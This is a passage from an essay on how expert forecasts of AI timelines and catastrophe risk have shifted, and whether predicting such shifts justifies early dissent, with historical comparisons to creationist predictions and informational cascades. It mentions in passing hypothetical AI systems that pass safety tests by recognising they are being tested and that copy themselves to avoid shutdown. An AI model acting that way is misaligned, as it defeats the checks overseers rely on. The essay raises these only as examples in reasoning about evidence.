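The forecasts of named individuals avoid the problem of changing samples. The Metaculus community's date for general AI, which moved much closer between 2021 and 2023, has this problem because anyone may join or leave. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) observes that an aggregate can move solely because different people are forecasting.

The same post follows a set of forecasters who have each published several dates for AGI. In 2023 and 2024 they mostly moved their dates earlier. In 2025 everyone who revised their date moved it later, except Benjamin Todd. Between January and April 2026 everyone who revised their date moved it earlier again.

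Forecasts from the AI Futures Project, the group around Daniel Kokotajlo, have moved both later and earlier. In spring 2025, its members published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes human programmers within about two years. Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic then moved their AGI dates later over the rest of that year. The group's main milestone is now the automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's update for the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), which the group published in August, moved the dates only slightly earlier, though members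 said they were somewhat more confident in them.

In 2025, many of the best-known forecasters moved their predicted dates for AGI later, but they changed direction between the panel's two readings, in the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. The panel's experts rated AI's importance slightly higher at the second reading than at the first. Two readings can't show whether their opinion rose steadily or dipped and then recovered.

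### Predicting the next revision

The visualization post accepts that a rational person can't expect to update in a particular direction, but treats other people's histories of updating as useful information. Those histories suggest how the writer's own view may soon change, and the post concludes, "I take that as evidence that I should update now." This is a short version of the argument for early dissent, and the post's data allow a rough test of it.

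Someone who followed the trend at the end of 2024 would have moved their date earlier, just before nearly everyone moved theirs later. If they had followed the new trend at the end of 2025, they would have moved their date later, just before everyone who revised moved theirs earlier. This record contains only these two turning points.

Extrapolating the trend would have worked better on AI Impacts' main question. The 2022, 2023 and 2024 rounds were about fourteen months apart. The forecast date fell by 12 years between the first two, so someone who expected the same drop again would have predicted 2035 for the December 2024 round. The result was 2042, so the prediction would have had the right direction but been seven years too early. Extrapolating from 2016 to 2022, when the date moved by only two years, would not have predicted the 12-year drop. Predicting it would have required foreseeing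 ChatGPT, which came out between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, or at least how good it would be.

The survey series contain few forecasts of how their own results will change, because the organizers seldom ask researchers to predict what researchers will say next time. Dissenters who later say the shift was obvious usually can't point to a numerical forecast they wrote down beforehand.

Slow publication makes some predictions look better than they are. The 2024 results were 21 months old when they came out. Anyone who predicts that the next published date will be earlier than 2042 may well be right, but is therefore partly guessing what researchers already think, which nobody has yet measured.

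There have also been very few survey rounds. AI Impacts' main date has moved earlier in all three revisions. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, all three would have gone the same way a quarter of the time. The first was only a year or two, small enough to be noise. Answers to the question on extinction or disempowerment shifted between 2023 and 2024, but a single shift can't establish a trend. Combining the series adds limited evidence, because the people in all of them read the same news. When ten forecasters bring their dates forward in the same three months, they are probably reacting to the same few models, so their revisions are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

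### Forecasts that have come due

For short-term capabilities, one can check whether opinion moved towards what happened. Most of the results so far suggest that experts expected too little.

Participants in the 2022 tournament forecast how well AI systems would score by June 2025 on MATH (mathematics), MMLU (general knowledge) and QuALITY (reading long passages). The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) found that experts had given the results that AI systems reached probabilities of only 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%, respectively. Superforecasters had underestimated progress even more, as they did with the mathematics olympiad. In a separate study, most of the 46 biosecurity experts predicted that AI would not cross one critical threshold until 2030, but it had done so by early 2025.

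The panel's most striking miss was its forecast of how long a software task an AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a skilled person needs. When the institute's survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, which managed 3.1 hours. In less than three weeks, AI had covered more than four-fifths of the rise that experts had expected by the end of the year.

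These misses are not fully independent, since most of them have the same cause, the general improvement in language models. But they were all in the same direction, and several groups of forecasters made them. The upward revisions on this kind of question were justified, and larger ones would have been more accurate.

In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, checked a set of forecasts for 2025. People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later. The second group was slightly ahead, by a margin that could easily be luck, so the results don't show that people with early dates for AGI were right. Lifland has a fairly early date, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, expects AGI to take decades. A crucial disagreement between them is whether big gains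 on benchmarks will lead to equally big changes outside them, and another year of benchmark results won't settle that.

It is too early to tell whether these forecasts have become more accurate. Researchers' forecast for machine intelligence moved from 2061 to 2042, which is an improvement if it arrives in 2035 but not if it arrives in 2090. Some of the survey's milestones can be checked much sooner. In 2023, respondents gave at least even odds that AI would be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028. They also expected AI to be able to write a bestselling novel slightly before 2030, whereas the 2022 respondents had said after 2050. Of 32 such milestones, 21 had moved earlier and 11 had not, even in the year of the largest jump.

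Risk estimates will be the hardest to check. In 2026 the median expert gave a 0.3% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave 0.1%. Suppose an outsider thinks each group is equally likely to have the right figure. If 2030 passes without such a catastrophe, his confidence in the superforecasters' figure should rise from 50% to 50.05%.

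## Whether predicted shifts justify early dissent about AI risk

Past surveys of AI experts give an outsider little to extrapolate from. The best-known argument for worrying about AI early relies instead on what people can predict about themselves. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith published it in 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. He had noticed that many people became much more worried about an AI catastrophe after trying a new model. If they could have foreseen both the better model and their own alarm, he argued, they should have been worried already.

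### Carlsmith's argument

Carlsmith used his own forecast as an example. His 2021 report put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%. He also gave a 65% chance that people would by then have built the kind of advanced, goal-pursuing systems that could cause one. If nearly all the risk came from such systems, the risk once they existed was 5% / 65%, or 7.7%. He had in effect predicted that, when faced with machines better than humans at science, strategy and persuasion, he would feel about 92% sure that things would turn out all right. On reflection, he expected to be much more frightened than that, and he soon more than doubled his estimate.

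The 1/k limit implies that in 2021 he should have given such an increase at most a 50% chance. He asked whether he had seen enough alarming evidence since then to justify the increase, and acknowledged that his original estimate might have been wrong.

He thinks people often hold a belief without feeling it. In April 2023 he read about an experiment in which researchers put 25 AI characters in a small simulated town, where they held a Valentine's Day party. Reading about it made him take the idea that we live in a computer simulation more seriously. But a year earlier he would have said that somebody was very likely to run an experiment like this, so the news should hardly have affected him. He worries that people will react to advanced AI in the same way, after years of agreeing in the abstract that it is coming.

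The argument also works only if the later fear reflects better judgement than the present calm, which is harder to establish. Suppose someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% thinks she would be 90% likely to feel frightened by advanced AI if it were going to cause one, and 80% likely if it weren't. Feeling frightened should then raise her estimate only to 5.6%. If she would be just 20% likely to feel frightened by harmless AI, it should raise her estimate to 19%. Carlsmith calls this a judgement call, and he generally trusts his later self, whether that self is more frightened or less.

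He also challenged people who base their credence in AI risk on what others think. Some say they will stay below 1% until the experts start to worry, or below 0.1% until the argument appears in a journal like *Nature*. If they think either event is fairly likely, they may have to raise their figure now.

### What has happened since 2023

Many experts have since said publicly that they are worried. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) quotes a May 2023 statement, signed by prominent AI scientists, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. By the end of 2024, the median researcher in AI Impacts' surveys gave a 10% chance of extinction or a similar loss of control. Anyone who promised in 2021 to raise their estimate above 1% once the experts worried should now do so or explain which experts they meant.

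The case is less clear for people who were waiting for journals. *AI Survival Stories* (2026), published in *Philosophy of AI*, includes rough estimates of the probability that AI will destroy humanity. AI Impacts' 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, is in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. Neither journal is as prominent as *Nature*, and editors who publish a survey are vouching for its methods, not for its respondents' fears. Someone who didn't specify which journal they were waiting for, or what a paper in it would have to show, can keep waiting indefinitely.

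In the example where Carlsmith's probability of doom came to 42%, he called the imaginary future model GPT-6. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after naming it as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability. The name alone doesn't show that Astra is the kind of model Carlsmith imagined, since he used "GPT-6" for any much better model and left readers to decide what "scary smart" meant. But readers who wrote down their own numbers in 2023 can now check whether they have kept to them.

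The check constrains very confident sceptics the most. Carlsmith cites the philosopher David Thorstad, who had put the risk at one in five million and later said even that was too high. If someone with this credence had also thought that GPT-6 was more likely than not to be as good as it is, his credence after trying it should still be below one in 2.5 million. If trying the model has instead raised his credence to 1%, a 50,000-fold increase, he should admit that his first figure was careless.

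To find out whether GPT-6 alarmed people in general, researchers would need the same people's credences from before and after its release. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel about AI catastrophes before the release, between 19 May and 10 June 2026. If it asks the panel the same questions again, comparing the answers will test Carlsmith's prediction better than personal stories can.

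One detailed personal story shows why. The writer of *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* had published an estimate of 3.38% about a year earlier. A fivefold rise looks like a striking conversion. But the writer reaches the figure in two steps, and the first step, an estimate based only on the arguments, rose just from 37.5% to 42.2%. The second step adjusts for the opinions of other people. The old adjustment cut the estimate more than tenfold, and the writer now thinks it was a mistake. The new one gives superforecasters, whose median for a major AI catastrophe by 2050 was 0.88%, a weight of 60%:

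0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%.

If the first step had stayed at 37.5%, the new adjustment would have produced 15.5%, so a year of news about AI accounts for only about 2 of the 14 points. The writer admits that the 60% is largely arbitrary and that they could have combined the two estimates on a logarithmic scale instead. Averaging the log odds with the same weights would have given 4.9%.

### The sceptic's mirror argument

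Carlsmith points out that sceptics can use the same reasoning. Someone who thinks a claim is false should usually expect the evidence to count against it. A person who thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely should therefore expect reassuring news, such as progress stalling, researchers learning to see what is going on inside a model, or the deceptive behaviour that people fear failing to appear. A sceptic who also believes in early dissent can argue that experts will become less worried when they see this news, so outsiders should worry less now.

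A footnote in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes two hypothetical people who illustrate the uses and limits of this argument. Each would learn something about the danger of AI from the answer to a particular question.

| | Credence now | 80% chance of moving to | 20% chance of moving to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned person | 25% | 29.7% | 6.2% |
| Sceptic | 1% | 0.41% | 3.37% |

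The sceptic will probably be reassured and the concerned person will probably become more alarmed, but the expected change in each person's estimate is zero. So a sceptic may be right that he will probably feel calmer in ten years and still have no reason to lower his estimate today. To predict that the experts will become less worried on average, he must know something they don't.

Few people make the mirror argument in full, though several are committed to part of it. Yann LeCun, one of the best-known AI researchers, puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at effectively zero, so he has to expect that almost nothing he sees will alarm him. In the 2023 study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450 among the sceptics and 2045 among the concerned group. The sceptics' date amounts to a forecast that the concerned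 group will be surprised by how little has happened by mid-century.

An earlier version of the argument has already failed. One reader of Carlsmith's essay recalled that between about 2018 and 2021, a few people extrapolated an OpenAI estimate that the computing power used in training doubled every 3.4 months. At that rate, a training run would cost around a trillion dollars by 2025, which nobody could pay. They therefore expected an "AI winter", a long period of little progress and little funding, unless general AI arrived first. But computing power had been doubling only about every six to ten months, so the companies could keep increasing it.

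Sceptics also have an argument about who should change their mind. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*, one commenter suggested that worried people rely on long arguments because they have to explain why a break with the past will happen, whereas sceptics need only point out that it never has. Another commenter thought this was probably right, but said that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that one that can't persuade people with excellent forecasting records is nowhere near good enough. The commenter added that the concerned have more at stake, since if they are right they are among the most important people in history.

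The mirror argument works only if a dangerous world would look different from a safe one before it was too late. Carlsmith accepts that things could seem fairly normal until shortly before a disaster, in which case years of calm would be weak evidence of safety. But that possibility doesn't justify ignoring all good news. He once heard someone say that they would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical arguments for comfort, and he objected that evidence doesn't work that way. By contrast, the concerned group in the 2023 study agreed that they would be less worried if, by 2030, testers had found no AI able to copy itself and avoid shutdown.

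### Speed, familiarity and risk

An outsider's confidence that AI will advance quickly is not enough to conclude that the experts will become more worried. The two groups in the 2023 study already agreed that powerful AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They still ended far apart on the risk because they disagreed about whether AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

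Even among people worried about AI, expecting AGI sooner is only weakly correlated with expecting a catastrophe. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit on existential risk answered a survey asking when they expected AGI and how likely they thought extinction or permanent disempowerment was. The correlation was −0.25, so differences in dates could account for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates.

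Average concern among experts might also be predicted to rise as more of them learn about AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned, but this may be because worried people choose to study it. The 2023 study is better evidence of whether learning raises concern, since it gave sceptics a reason to study the case for concern. They spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and their median estimate hardly rose.

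Alarm can lower the risk. Six concerned participants in that study reduced their estimates, and three said this was because policymakers and the public had started to take notice of AI after GPT-4. *My P(doom) is 17.42%* also reports greater hope that people would stop a rogue AI in time, after companies and governments responded to the incidents of the past year. So a person who foresees a wave of alarm has a reason to be less worried if the alarmed people will take effective precautions.

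The same uncertainty applies to accidents. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives a 62% chance that by 2050 an event caused by AI will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Some forecasters expect such a warning event to lead to protective rules before anything much worse happens. Others might take the first big accident as proof that people who worried about AI were right. An outsider who thinks an accident is likely may therefore still not know whether it would raise or lower experts' estimates of the risk.

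### Who gets heard

On 9 September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* described an online panic over a resignation. Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving the AI company Anthropic, had accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives, and his post had more than 110 million views. His colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads an AI safety team, publicly agreed and put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10%.

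The three people who became calmer because policymakers were paying attention appear in a footnote of a long research report. Shifts toward alarm can be expected to get more publicity, because a researcher who becomes alarmed may resign and explain why, whereas one who becomes less worried just goes on working. Suppose 40 people in a field become more worried and 30 become less worried, and journalists write about ten of the first group and one of the second. Readers will see a ratio of ten to one, though the true ratio is four to three.

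Hubinger may not have changed his mind. TechSpot quotes him as saying that the risk from current models is low and that he is worried about a superintelligence that might emerge once AI systems improve themselves. He gave no earlier figure to compare with the new one. Axios notes that influential people have said similar things for years: Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, Elon Musk at up to 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance in 2025 that things would go "really, really badly". Many of those 110 million views came from people discovering what researchers thought, so they are not evidence that the researchers had changed their minds.

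Collective statements have the same problem. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies, including some of their leaders, signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help slow the whole industry to a deliberate pace. In September, Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others published a paper. Hinton and Bengio had already signed the extinction statement in 2023, so their names on another warning add little. The employees' signatures are more interesting, because people rarely ask the government to restrain their employer.

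There are at least three ways to explain those signatures. The employees may have become more worried. They may have been worried for years and felt safe to say so only when enough colleagues had signed, as in Kuran's model of concealed opinion. Or they may think the risk is the same as before but have changed their minds about whether government action would help. The signatures don't show how large the employees think the risk is, so we can't tell from the letter which explanation is right. Someone who predicted in 2023 that people in the industry would become more outspoken was right, but this doesn't show that he was right about the danger.

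No evidence so far settles the dispute about long-term AI risk. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) observes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds, and forecasters' track records have been little help. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, only 38 of the 172 questions in its 2022 tournament had answers, and those favoured neither side. More answers are due in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. A "yes" would again show that superforecasters underestimate AI progress, but both groups could still be wrong about whether AI is dangerous.

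### A calculation with the 2026 survey

In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 5% chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median was 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Suppose an outsider starts at 5%, treats the median as the experts' average, and tries to predict what the median will be in 2031.

An alarmed outsider might give a 70% chance of a rise to 10%, a 20% chance of no change and a 10% chance of a fall to 2%. He thinks 90% of any movement will be evidence-driven. A sceptic might give a 10% chance of the rise, a 30% chance of no change and a 60% chance of the fall. He thinks 90% of a fall would be evidence-driven but only 30% of a rise, because he expects fashion and publicity to cause most of a rise. Each then adjusts his estimate from 5% by the amount of evidence-driven movement he expects. The last two rows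 of the table repeat the calculation with a possible rise to 25%, which is roughly the concerned group's starting estimate in 2023 on a somewhat different question.

| Forecast | 90% of any movement is evidence-driven | 90% of a fall, 30% of a rise |
|---|---|---|
| Alarmed, rise to 10% | 7.9% | 5.8% |
| Sceptical, rise to 10% | 3.8% | 3.5% |
| Alarmed, rise to 25% | 17.3% | 8.9% |
| Sceptical, rise to 25% | 5.2% | 4.0% |

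Under their own assumptions, the alarmed outsider should be at 7.9% and the sceptic at 3.5%. The sceptic would move only to 3.8% if he accepted the outsider's view of what drives opinion, but to 5.8% if he instead accepted the outsider's forecast of the rise. The forecast therefore matters more in the first two rows.

The size of the possible rise matters most. Changing it from 10% to 25% moves the alarmed outsider's estimate from 7.9% to 17.3%. A large enough possible rise can even put a sceptic above the present consensus. The sceptic in the bottom row thinks a fall is six times as likely as a rise, but if he treats both kinds of movement alike, his estimate should be 5.2%. An estimate of 5% can fall by at most five points but could rise by many times that, so a small chance of a very large rise can outweigh a probable fall. No survey has measured how large a rise is plausible, so either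 outsider can get nearly any answer by choosing the size of the rise.

Predicting that experts will become more alarmed is also a strong claim. By the 1/k limit, rational experts who put the risk at 5% should see at most a 50% chance that their estimate ever reaches 10%, and at most a 20% chance that it ever reaches 25%. An outsider who puts either chance at 70% is claiming to know something important that the experts don't.

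If an outsider expects AI to advance quickly, he can use a simpler method. The experts have already said they would put the risk at 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. If he gives rapid progress a 75% chance and slow progress 25%, ignoring anything in between, he can calculate 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 2%, or 8%. This is almost the same as the 7.9% in the table, but he didn't have to predict anyone's opinion. He disagrees with the experts about the speed of AI progress, and he will find out within a few years whether he was right.

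### Preparing early

A person can prepare for a danger without thinking it has become more likely. For example, a house buyer who thinks the foundations are probably sound can still ask a builder what repairs would cost.

Several of the sceptics in the 2023 study wanted action on AI even at their own low estimates of the risk. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one said. Another thought that governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing most of humanity in the same way as to a 25% chance. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that philosophers who dismiss AI risk must think either that there is no risk worth mentioning or that people should ignore a real one, and that both positions are unreasonable.

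Suppose a safety programme would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by one hundredth, and that the catastrophe would kill 800 million people. If the risk is 5%, as the experts estimate, the programme saves 400,000 lives on average. If it is 2.4%, as the superforecasters estimate, the programme saves 192,000. A programme that is worth its cost on one estimate is very probably worth it on the other. Only extreme scepticism changes the answer, since at a risk of one in five million the programme would save about 16 lives on average even if the catastrophe killed all eight billion people. It is therefore often more useful to find out whether a programme would cut the risk by a hundredth than to argue about whether later experts will say 5% or 10%.

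Experts seem to think that precautions would work, though these are opinions about untried measures. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the full report of the study of 272 experts, the panel judged that with practical safeguards in place, only five types of risk, rather than 18, would have a chance of catastrophe above about 10%.

Preparing early can also be worthwhile when opinion isn't expected to move on average, because it might still move a long way. Suppose a government's advisers put the risk at 5%. They expect a set of tests in two years, with a 10% chance of raising their estimate to 41% and a 90% chance of lowering it to 1%, so the average is still 5%. At 41% they would urgently want trained inspectors in every AI company, but training takes three years. Suppose training them now costs $1 billion, and having them ready would be worth $30 billion if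 the estimate rises to 41%. The expected benefit is then $3 billion, so the government should start training them now, even though its advisers should keep their estimate at 5%.

If the inspectors took only a week to train, waiting for the tests would be better. Some precautions also have far greater downsides than training inspectors. A long halt to AI development would delay any benefits the technology might bring, including new medicines, so the decision could well depend on whether the risk is 5% or 0.1%.

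## How the argument is misused

Early dissenters claim to know what experts will later think, whereas a government can train inspectors early without knowing this. Some groups have made that claim, wrongly, for well over a century.

### Vindication that never comes

Glenn Morton, a former young-earth creationist, collected statements by creationists that scientists were abandoning evolution or soon would. *The Longest Running Failed Prediction in Creationism* (MacNeill, 2009) quotes his introduction, in which he observed that entire careers had passed without any such shift.

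The earliest such claims predate Darwin's theory and concern the age of the earth. *One Hundred and Eighty-Two Years of Bad Calls* (2007) reprints a few. In 1825 Granville Penn announced that geologists had at last conceded the biblical date of the Flood, no more than five or six thousand years ago. An 1840 geology book said that Penn's "Mosaic geology" would probably replace the two theories then leading the field.

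After Darwin published, people made such predictions about his theory. Thomas Kimber predicted the end of Darwinism at a Quaker meeting house in New York in November 1884, according to *False Spring* (2009), whose author sent the example to Morton for his collection. Beach (1912) put the supposed decline in his title, *Decadence of Darwinism*. In 2009, on the 150th anniversary of *On the Origin of Species*, MacNeill found a new podcast from the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design, with the message that "Darwinism is dead".

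Expert opinion had meanwhile moved in the opposite direction. TalkOrigins' *Claim CA110* (2003) estimates that almost all the relevant scientists were creationists before evolutionary theory, and that far fewer than 1% are now.

These predictions could survive so long because most of them had no date. John Murray wrote in 1840 that proofs of the Bible would "accumulate age by age" until they formed an irresistible blaze of truth, and nothing that happens in any one age can contradict that. If a prediction has a date, or even a rate, each decade without the predicted change counts against it. Suppose a creationist in 1912 gave even odds that biologists would one day abandon evolution, and thought that, if they were going to, there was a 20% chance of it happening in each decade until they did. His credence should have fallen to 44% after one decade without a collapse, 25% after five, and about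 10% by 2012.

Some creationists cited the names of dissenting scientists instead of dates. In *The Evolution Issue*, the evangelist T. T. Martin said he had listed 120 great scientists who rejected evolution, some of whom had first accepted it. A list like this can grow even as the share of scientists who hold the view shrinks. If a field grows from 1,000 people with 100 doubters to 100,000 with 500, the list becomes five times as long, but the doubters' share falls from 10% to 0.5%.

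The wording of a forecast matters too. MacNeill had written that the "modern evolutionary synthesis", the mid-twentieth-century version of the theory, was dead, but he stressed that evolution was not. Anyone who had predicted only that biologists would "give up Darwinism" could have claimed him as a convert.

Morton collected failed predictions from creationists alone, so his list can't show how often predictions of a shift in expert opinion fail in general. He also thought creationists made these predictions merely to keep hope alive, which is harder to establish than that the predictions were wrong.

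### Treating a likely direction as certain

Carlsmith warns against the slogan "just update all the way, bro", which he found in a post by Connor Leahy, a campaigner on AI risk. He imagines someone who has watched a candidate rise in the polls and is now 95% sure the candidate will win. This person reads the slogan and, to avoid updating predictably, becomes 100% sure.

He should have kept his earlier credence of 95%, like the woman who was 99% sure before she opened her newspaper. At 95%, he would have paid at most $95 for a ticket worth $100 if the candidate wins. Now he would pay $99, and by his own earlier estimate he would lose $4 on average. His error is also hard to undo, because conditionalization can't lower a credence of 100%. If he followed the rule strictly, he would still be certain after the candidate conceded.

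Carlsmith partly blames people who state the rule carelessly. He mentions a prominent AI pessimist who said that sane, self-respecting people don't update predictably, but left out the words "in expectation".

A dissenter can misuse the argument by becoming more confident in a claim than he expects the experts to become. Suppose he predicts that their average credence in a claim will rise from 20% to 40%, and he starts to speak of the claim as settled. Even if his forecast is exactly right, the experts will still, on average, think the claim more likely false than true. He could have avoided this mistake by averaging over the levels their credence might reach.

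### Accepting evidence in one direction only

In 2018, Carlsmith overheard someone who was worried about AI systems developing their own goals during training say that they would accept empirical arguments for concern but only a priori arguments for comfort. Carlsmith allows that the remark was offhand. But someone who follows this policy can work out its consequences in advance.

Suppose the worrier puts the chance that a kind of AI system is dangerous at 20%. A test gives an alarming result 60% of the time if the system is dangerous and 20% of the time if it is safe. An alarming result should raise his credence to 43%, and a reassuring one should lower it to 11%. If he ignores reassuring results and stays at 20%, his expected credence after the test is 26.4%, so before anyone runs the test, he expects it to make him more worried on average.

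The error grows with repetition. If the system is safe, about two of ten such tests will still be alarming. Someone who counts only those two will end up 69% confident that the system is unsafe, while counting all ten would have left them below 1%. They can predict this rise in advance, and an outsider could predict the same rise in a whole profession that filtered evidence this way. The outsider's forecast would be excellent, but it would be evidence only of the filtering, not of whether the system is safe.

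Sceptics also filter evidence. Carlsmith mentions the habit of deciding, once a machine has managed a feat, that the feat was never a sign of real AI. Someone who does this every time will never treat progress in AI as evidence against their view.

Good and bad news need not change a credence by the same amount, though. Suppose a dangerous system would pass a safety test 90% of the time, perhaps because it can tell that it is being tested, and a safe one would pass 99% of the time. If the worrier starts out 20% confident that the system is dangerous, a pass should lower his credence only to 18.5%, while a failure should raise it to 71%. He may change his mind very little after a pass, but he can't ignore it. To check himself, he can write down both updated figures before he sees the result.

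### Siding with the expected winner

People often tell opponents that they are on the wrong side of history. New Humanist suggests that this may be the internet's favourite argument, and finds it in disputes about abortion, eating meat and the war between Israel and Hamas. The magazine doubts that an imagined future audience is the best judge of what we do now. Its example is Marie Stopes, who pioneered birth control in Britain and was also a eugenicist. A well-read person in 1925 could have expected both birth control and eugenics to advance, and for some years both did. To join the winning side, that person would have had to decide which future year's opinion to use.

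The philosopher Karl Popper saw the same confidence in Marxists and fascists, political opponents who could not both be right about who would win. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he argued that both had borrowed their scheme of history from Hegel. The Marxists replaced Hegel's war of nations with a war of classes, and the fascists replaced it with a war of races.

Popper called the moral form of the error "moral futurism", the doctrine that coming might is right. It differs from the cruder doctrine that might is right only in looking to who will be strong instead of who is strong now. Someone who was sure in 1940 that Germany would win the war had reason to be afraid, and perhaps to emigrate, but no reason to think better of Nazism.

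A common objection to talk of the right side of history is that history has no course of its own. *Making Sense of the Right Side of History* (2022) sets out a version of the argument that does not assume that history has a course, and argues that this version also fails.

Defending the argument requires showing that later moral opinion is better than ours. The philosopher Michael Smith has argued that moral debate tends to end in agreement, and that this is good evidence for moral realism, roughly the view that some moral claims are true whatever people think of them. If reasoning produced the agreement, later opinion would deserve some trust. But moral views can also spread through causes other than argument, such as conquest and prosperity. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* assesses how strong Smith's evidence is, and its title refers to this rival possibility.

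Future changes in morality may still matter to us in other ways. In *The Normative Significance of Future Moral Revolutions*, Danaher and Hopster (2022) distinguish eight responses to the prospect of such changes, without endorsing any, and find that much depends on how certain we are about what is coming. Like Laudan's list of discarded theories, the expectation of an unspecified revolution may be a reason for doubt, but it doesn't favour any particular alternative.

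People inclined to side with the expected winner can ask what they would believe if they learned that the other side was going to win. Someone who would keep the same view isn't relying on the forecast, while someone who would switch needs to explain why the winning side will be right.

### Campaigning for the predicted shift

According to a passage reprinted by the Mises Institute, Marx thought that a scientist could forecast historical upheavals but could not steer society against them. He also thought that announcing the arrival of socialism would help bring it about by making people aware of the coming change and their parts in it, so a forecast of this kind is also a way to recruit supporters.

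In a more recent example, members of the Discovery Institute were telling the public that Darwinism was finished while the institute had an internal strategy paper for promoting intelligent design. The Wedge document, which leaked in 1999, included among its twenty-year goals seeing intelligent design become the dominant perspective in science, and its plan for getting there included a phase of publicity and opinion-making. Unlike Murray's forecast, this one had a date, and twenty years later intelligent design was nowhere near dominant.

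People misuse the argument when they count a shift in expert opinion that they are working to bring about as independent evidence that they were right, though there is nothing wrong with trying to change experts' minds. Suppose a campaigner expects the experts' average credence in a claim to rise by six points over ten years, but by only two if he and his allies stopped campaigning. He and his allies would then be causing the other four points. If they do this through pressure, those four points are not evidence about the claim. If they do it by showing the experts a good study, the four points reflect evidence he has already taken into account. Only the two points that would occur anyway could give him a reason to raise his own credence further, and only if evidence would cause them.

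Carlsmith notes that some forecasts about AI partly fulfil themselves. People who worry about AI had long feared a race between companies, and in early 2023 the head of Microsoft announced that one had begun. Carlsmith leaves open who predicted such things and who helped create them.

### When everyone forecasts everyone else

The dissenter discussed so far is one person outside the field. If the experts also adopt the views they expect their field to hold later, their consensus becomes a prediction of their future consensus.

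John Maynard Keynes described the problem in 1936 by comparing the stock market to a newspaper competition. Readers choose the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to the average choice. A sensible competitor picks the faces she expects others to expect others to pick, rather than those she likes best or thinks most people like best. The winning faces may therefore be ones that hardly any reader finds pretty.

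Suppose the experts in a field privately think on average that a claim is 30% likely, but a rumour spreads that the consensus will soon be 60%. If each expert simply adopts the expected consensus, they all say 60%, the rumour comes true, and the figure stays there. If each instead gives her own impression a weight of 10% and the expected consensus 90%, the average is 57% in the first year. If they then expect each year's average to be the next year's consensus, the average falls to 54.3% in the second year and is still above 40% after ten. An observer might attribute this steady fall to new evidence arriving slowly, although nobody has learned anything about the subject.

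People can also mislead one another just by copying. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch named this process an "informational cascade" in 1992. In one illustration, an experimenter tosses a coin to choose between two urns, one with two red balls and a blue, the other with two blue and a red. A hundred people then take turns secretly drawing a ball from the chosen urn, putting it back, and announcing which urn they think it is.

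1. The first person draws red and says "the red urn".
2. The second also draws red and says the same.
3. The third draws blue. She can tell that the first two drew red, so the balls stand at two to one, and she says "the red urn" too.
4. The fourth learns nothing from the third, who would have said this whatever she drew. He is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him.

An onlooker now hears a hundred people agree, but only the first two announcements contain information, and two red balls justify only 80% confidence. If people go by their own ball whenever they find the urns equally likely, the group settles on the wrong urn about one time in five. If they had all shown their balls, they would have been wrong less than one time in a thousand.

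An early dissenter who hears the first two announcements can correctly predict the other ninety-eight, but he still has evidence about the urn from only two balls. The agreement is also fragile. If somebody shows the group two blue balls drawn from the urn, they are back at even odds, and the next person's draw could lead them to agree on the opposite answer.

Lewis acknowledges that modesty can be parasitic, because if everyone defers, nobody looks for new evidence and soon no opinion is worth deferring to. He complains that effective altruists and rationalists, the communities he belongs to, praise independent thought while deferring heavily to a few admired members.

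### Counting one opinion several times

Experts who average instead of copying can still go wrong, as Charlie did when he put the oak tree at 0.6 instead of 0.53. The 0.6 he heard from Beatrice was already an average of Adam's 0.8 and her own 0.4, so he counted Adam's opinion one and a half times and hers only half a time.

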